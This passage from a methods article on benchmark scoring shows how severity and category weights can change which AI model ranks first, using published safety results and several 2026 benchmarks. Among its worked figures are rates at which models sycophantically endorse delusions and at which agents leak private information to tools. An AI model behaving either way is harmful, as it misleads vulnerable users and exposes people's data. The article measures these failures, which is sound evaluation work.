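Defenders of severity weights can reply that an evaluator who rejects them because the right values are unknown has still chosen weights, and that equal weights are no better justified. A macro average implies that, when both kinds of conversation are equally common, endorsing a delusion is exactly as bad as praising a weak novel, and few people believe that.

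This reply is largely right about harm, and rough weights can track it surprisingly well. In the earlier case, where a failure in one of four categories did 100 times as much harm as a failure in any of the others, equal weights gave a correlation of 0.51 with total harm. If the evaluator guesses that failures in that category are ten times as bad, the correlation rises to 0.99, even though the guess is too low by a factor of ten.

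Setting a weight too high also makes the score track harm less well. If all four categories are equally harmful, a weight of ten on one of them reduces the score's correlation with harm from 1 to 0.64. When the categories are equally common, uncorrelated and equally variable, a weight of ten on one category tracks harm better than equal weights only if that category is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as each of the others.

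Equal weights leave the evaluator less to adjust after seeing the results, provided the categories are already fixed, and they usually make the score less noisy. An evaluator who has a stake in the outcome, or only a few severe items, may therefore have good reason to prefer them, even though the resulting score is a worse measure of harm.

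## Checking whether the weights decide the ranking

People who disagree about the weights may still agree on which model is better, because two models often stay in the same order under every reasonable set of weights. An evaluator can check this from the category rates, without running the models again.

### The reversal condition

Let d_c be model A's rate in category c minus model B's. The difference between their headline scores is then

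S_A − S_B = Σ w_c × d_c

and the order of the models reverses where this sum changes sign. If the rates measure failures, A is better when the sum is negative.

If A's failure rate is no higher than B's in any category, no weights can put B ahead. If each model is better in at least one category, some weights will reverse the order, because an evaluator could put all the weight on a category where the trailing model does better. The evaluator then needs to know how much the weights would have to change to reverse the order, and whether anyone would defend those weights.

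In the invented evaluation, the differences are −10 points for false claims, −4 for weak work, +15 for disputes and +20 for delusional beliefs. The weighted sum is −4.5 points with the micro weights and +5.25 with the macro weights. If an evaluator blends the two and gives the macro weights a share λ, the difference is −4.5 + 9.75λ, so B is better when λ is above about 0.46. At λ = 0.46, false claims have 44% of the weight, weak work 25%, disputes 17% and delusional beliefs 14%.

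The evaluator can also change one category's weight and keep the others in proportion. If m is the weighted mean of the differences in the other categories, category k reverses the order when its weight reaches

w_k = m / (m − d_k)

provided m and d_k have opposite signs. Starting from the micro weights, the order reverses if delusional beliefs go from 5% to 22% of the weight, or if disputes go from 10% to 31%. Starting from the macro weights, it reverses if false claims go from 25% to 51%, or if weak work goes from 25% to 68%.

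Sometimes an evaluator can defend an order of importance but not exact weights. Suppose delusional beliefs should have at least as much weight as disputes, disputes at least as much as weak work, and weak work at least as much as false claims. Every set of weights in this order is a mixture of four sets: all the weight on delusional beliefs, half each on delusional beliefs and disputes, a third each on those two and weak work, and a quarter on each category. The differences under these four are +20, +17.5, +10.3 and +5.25 points, all positive, so B is better under every set of weights in this order. With the opposite order of importance, the four differences are −10, −7, +0.3 and +5.25, so the result depends on the exact weights.

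The order has to apply to the weights themselves, because in a score for expected harm the most severe category can have the smallest weight if it is rare enough.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking

OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.5 on its challenging prompts are a real example of the check. Each score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's content policies, so higher is better and a positive difference means GPT-5.5 scored higher.

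| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| Harassment | 79.0% | 82.2% | +3.2 |
| Extremism | 100.0% | 92.5% | −7.5 |
| Hate | 94.3% | 86.8% | −7.5 |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 95.9% | −2.8 |
| Violence | 83.1% | 84.6% | +1.5 |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 92.5% | −0.8 |
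| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 94.1% | −2.5 |
| **Equal-category mean** | **93.6%** | **91.8%** | **−1.8** |

GPT-5.5 does better in three of the nine categories (harassment, violence and violent illicit behaviour). With the other eight categories weighted equally, harassment would need about 43% of the total weight to put GPT-5.5 ahead, about six times as much as each of the others. Violence would need 60%, and violent illicit behaviour 73%. If an evaluator raised all three together, each would need about four times the weight of each of the other six. Few people would choose such weights for a general safety score, so the order of the two scores doesn't depend much on the weights.

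The hate score is doubtful because of the translation requests mentioned earlier. Without that category, the means are 93.5% and 92.4%, and harassment would need 35% of the weight to reverse the order. Even if GPT-5.5 had scored 100% on hate, it would still trail by 0.3 points over the nine categories, but harassment would then need only 20% of the weight to reverse the order. With hate and extremism both excluded, the two models are practically tied, at 92.5% and 92.4%.

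Sampling error is a bigger concern than the weights. OpenAI considers the two models on par and says most of the regressions aren't statistically significant. Its table has no item counts, so a reader can't compute a micro average or a standard error. For extremism, 92.5% could mean three failures in 40 items. The other model had none, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24 on Fisher's exact test). But 92.5% could also mean 30 failures in 400, which would be very hard to explain by chance.

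OpenAI's table also includes two older models. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored at least as high as GPT-5.1 Thinking in every category, so no choice of weights can put GPT-5.1 Thinking ahead. GPT-5.2 Thinking has a mean of 93.7%, 0.1 points above GPT-5.4 Thinking. Raising the weight of self-harm from 11% to 15% would reverse their order.

### Trying many sets of weights

An evaluator with many models can recompute the ranking under several sets of weights. The simplest test uses named alternatives, such as the micro average, the macro average, traffic shares and one set of severity weights. The results are easy to interpret because each alternative corresponds to a question somebody might ask. But the evaluator chooses the alternatives, and can leave out one that would change the ranking. Fixing the list before running the models prevents this.

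Another test is to change one weight at a time, for example by tripling it or setting it to zero. This shows which category matters most, but it misses changes that matter only in combination. In the invented example, starting from the micro weights, A stays ahead if the evaluator triples only the weight of delusional beliefs or only that of disputes, but B is ahead if the evaluator triples both.

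To test combinations of weights, the evaluator generates thousands of random sets and counts how often each model comes first. If every set of four weights that sum to 1 is equally likely, B is better than A in 80% of draws. This doesn't mean that B has an 80% chance of being the better model, because nobody believes that all weights are equally reasonable. The figure also depends on the list of categories, just as the macro average does. If the evaluator splits false claims into four topics, and each model's rate is the same in all four, B is better in only 35% of draws.

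It's therefore better to draw weights from ranges that someone has defended, such as 5% to 20% for delusional beliefs. For a single pair of models, the evaluator can use a small linear programme instead of random draws. The difference between the two scores is linear in the weights, so its largest and smallest values lie at corners of the permitted region, and the programme can find them. If both values have the same sign, no permitted weights reverse the order.

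None of these tests accounts for noise in the rates. To account for it, the evaluator can resample the items within each category, recompute both models' rates on the same resampled items, draw a set of weights, and record which model comes first. Repeating this many times shows how much of the instability in the ranking comes from the weights and how much from having too few items.

In the invented example, sampling error matters a great deal. The order reverses when the macro weights make up 46% of the blend, but A's lead is statistically significant only while they make up less than about 11%. For every blend beyond that, including the pure macro average, the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. (These intervals again treat the two models' responses as independent.)

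### Rankings that weights can hardly change

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) tested the weights in *StoreBench* against named alternatives. In this benchmark, an AI agent runs a simulated online clothing shop. The score gives 70% weight to growth in the shop's net assets ("business"), 20% to shipping on time and handling returns ("reliability"), and 10% to attending every period of the simulation ("continuity"). Every model and the human experts scored 1.000 on continuity.

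| Operator | Business | Reliability | Score with weights of 70/20/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 |

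Raghuvanshi and colleagues recomputed the models' scores with weights of 50/40/10 and with business alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped under 50/40/10.

The reversal condition gives a stronger result than these three sets of weights. In 20 of the 21 pairs of models, the same model ranks higher on both business and reliability, so no weights can reverse their order. Only Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol can change places. With continuity fixed at 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol moves ahead of Gemini when reliability has more than about 31% of the weight.

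The comparison with humans is less secure. Raghuvanshi and colleagues report that human experts outscored every model, but DeepSeek did better on business. With continuity at 10%, the humans lead only if reliability has more than about 13% of the weight. Their lead of 0.008 is also small compared with the standard error of the human mean, which is about 0.03 (a standard deviation of 0.16 over 33 runs). The humans were allowed one retry and contributed one selected result per run, while the models' scores averaged three unselected attempts. DeepSeek also passed the benchmark's thresholds more often than the humans did (49% against 39%).

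Severity weights can also make little difference within a single system. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a question-answering system for UK building regulations on 150 questions, each labelled by how serious the safety consequences of an error would be. Weighting errors by consequence raised the error rate by only 0.005 on average, which was within the uncertainty. The system therefore made errors about as often on high-consequence questions as on the rest.

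A small change like this is informative because it could have been much larger. If the heaviest item counts k times as much as the lightest, weighting can change an error rate by at most

(√k − 1) / (√k + 1)

Weighting can lower a score by at most 27 percentage points when weights range from 1 to 3, and by at most 52 points when they range from 1 to 10. It lowers the score this much only when all the errors are on the heaviest items and all the correct answers are on the lightest. A result for one system doesn't carry over to another, so an evaluator comparing two systems has to check both.

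Reporting weighted and unweighted rates together makes this check easy. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for AI agents that pass private information to software tools that don't need it. Suppose two agents each have 80 opportunities to leak low-sensitivity information, with a weight of 1, and 20 to leak high-sensitivity information, with a weight of 5. The first agent leaks eight of each, which gives it an unweighted leakage rate of 16% and a weighted rate of 27%. The second leaks 13 of low sensitivity and three of high sensitivity, so both its rates are 16%. The gap between the two rates shows whether an agent's leaks are concentrated in the most sensitive information.

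Hu and colleagues also combine five leakage rates into an index, each with a weight of 20%. The five are the plain rate, the weighted rate, an average over tools, a rate for free-text fields and a rate for the middle steps of a task. A leak in a free-text note halfway through a task can raise all five, while a leak in a structured field at the last step raises three, so weighting the rates equally doesn't weight each leak equally. Hu and colleagues report the five rates along with the index, so readers can try other weights.

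### Rankings that depend on the mix

Larger changes in the mix of items can reorder many models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 open-weight models and found that 29.5% of pairs (31 of 105) had one order in science and the opposite order in art and sports. This comparison is extreme because it moves all the weight from one subject to the other. The other 74 pairs, or about 70%, keep their order under every blend of the two subjects.

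The same paper tested more realistic mixes, using sets of 1,000 questions built in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and with the subject mixes of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. After 100 repetitions of each, a model's accuracy differed by 3.39 points on average between the mixes where it did best and worst. In 53.3% of comparisons between two mixes, a model's ranks differed significantly. Those differences could be small, because with enough repetitions even a tiny shift in average rank becomes significant. It's more useful to know whether the mix changes a decision. In a test for a legal chatbot, the two best models under a general mix changed places when the questions were restricted to legal reasoning with free-form answers.

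*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models judge the urgency of medical problems on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Of the 527 cases with a single correct level, 262 were emergencies. Emergencies therefore carry about half of the total weight in pooled accuracy, but only a quarter when the four levels count equally.

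Linzmayer and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. τ was 0.818, meaning that six of the 66 pairs were reversed. No model moved more than three places. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last, but every model's accuracy fell.

Leaving out posts from a medical forum on Reddit, about a third of the cases, had a larger effect. It reversed the order of eight pairs and moved GPT-5-mini from third to eighth. GPT-5-mini's accuracy barely changed, from 78.0% to about 77.8%, but five models passed it because they had done worse on the Reddit posts than on the remaining cases.

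Opus 4.7 stayed first in all of these tests, but they varied only how much each level or source counted. They didn't test how much each kind of error counted. Opus judged 7.1% of cases less urgent than they were and 7.7% more urgent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 2.5% and 18.2%. If an error that understates urgency counts u times as much as one that overstates it, Gemini does better when

18.2 + 2.5u < 7.7 + 7.1u

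or when u is above about 2.3. Understating urgency can delay care for a serious condition, while overstating it can crowd emergency departments with people who don't need to be there. Many doctors might well put the ratio above 2.3, in which case the model that ranked first in every test would not be the best choice.

The answer format also affected the ranking, with Opus falling from first to sixth in accuracy when the models replied in ordinary conversation instead of choosing a level. A test of the weights can show only that a ranking is stable for the items and scoring rules the evaluator used.

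Some weights are hidden in the way a metric is averaged. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether research agents could find the papers that experts cited in 72 published surveys. It pooled recall over all the surveys but averaged precision survey by survey, then combined the two into F1. A survey with a long list of references therefore counts for more in recall but not in precision. Perplexity's agent has an F1 of 7.01% and DeepSeek's has 6.97%, so averaging recall and precision the same way could reverse their order. That gap is negligible anyway, because the standard deviation of recall between runs was as high as 3 points. The choice of average is unlikely to affect first place, since OpenAI's o3 was well ahead with 24.41%.

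### High rank correlation and a new leader

Evaluators often rank the models under two sets of weights and report the correlation between the rankings. A high correlation means that the overall order is similar, but a different model may still come first.

The comparison of DNA models by Ledneva and colleagues, where the micro and macro rankings correlated at 0.988, can illustrate why. Without ties, the rank correlation of n models is

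ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ D_i² / (n × (n² − 1))

where D_i is the number of places that model i moves. With 40 models, a correlation of 0.988 corresponds to a sum of squared moves of about 128. The first and ninth models could swap places, each moving eight, and the correlation would still be 0.988 if nothing else changed. If every model swapped with a neighbour (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the correlation would be even higher, at 0.996.

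Adding weak models to a comparison raises the correlation further, because they stay near the bottom under any weights and so add many pairs whose order never changes. These pairs don't help a reader choose between the top two models.

Kendall's τ also does not show which models changed places. When Linzmayer and colleagues left out any one of their three smallest sources, τ was 0.970, which means that one pair of neighbours swapped. It would have been the same if the first and second models had swapped, but Linzmayer and colleagues also state that the first and last models kept their places.

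It's better to test whether a paper's claim holds under both averages. Ledneva and colleagues argue that a larger DNA model isn't always better, and count 25 cases where a model did better than one at least five times its size. They got the same count with the micro and macro averages, which supports their claim more directly than the correlation does.

A stable overall ranking can also be wrong for a particular user. GenomeOcean-500M scores 0.131 higher than eccDNAMamba in Ledneva and colleagues' macro average, but 0.124 lower on chromatin accessibility (predicting which parts of the genome are open to other molecules). Chromatin accessibility, one of 13 categories, would need about 55% of the weight to reverse the order of the two models. That is too much for a general score, but a laboratory that studies only chromatin accessibility should give it 100%.

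### What to publish

Readers can do most of these checks themselves if the evaluator publishes the following:

- **Rates and counts.** For every model and category, give the category rate and the number of items. Say what counts as one item and whether a high score is good or bad. Separate categories where different kinds of error have different consequences, as with understating and overstating urgency.
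- **Weights and their source.** Give each weight as a number, including when all of them are equal. Say where the weights came from, what the score is supposed to measure, and whether the evaluator fixed them before seeing the results.
- **Uncertainty.** Give an interval for the difference between models, not just for each model's score. Readers can calculate this themselves if they have the item-level results, because the models answered the same items.
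- **The range over which the claim holds.** Say which weights would reverse the main comparison, and whether the models would be distinguishable under the main alternatives.

For the invented evaluation, the statement could be short:

Model A was sycophantic on 16.5% of items and model B on 21.0%, a difference of 4.5 points (95% interval 1.1 to 7.9). These figures count every item equally, and the number of items in each category doesn't reflect real use. The order reverses if delusional beliefs get more than 22% of the weight instead of 5%, or if disputes get more than 31% instead of 10%, with the other weights kept in proportion. With equal weights for the four categories, B's rate is 5.25 points lower than A's (−0.1 to 10.6).
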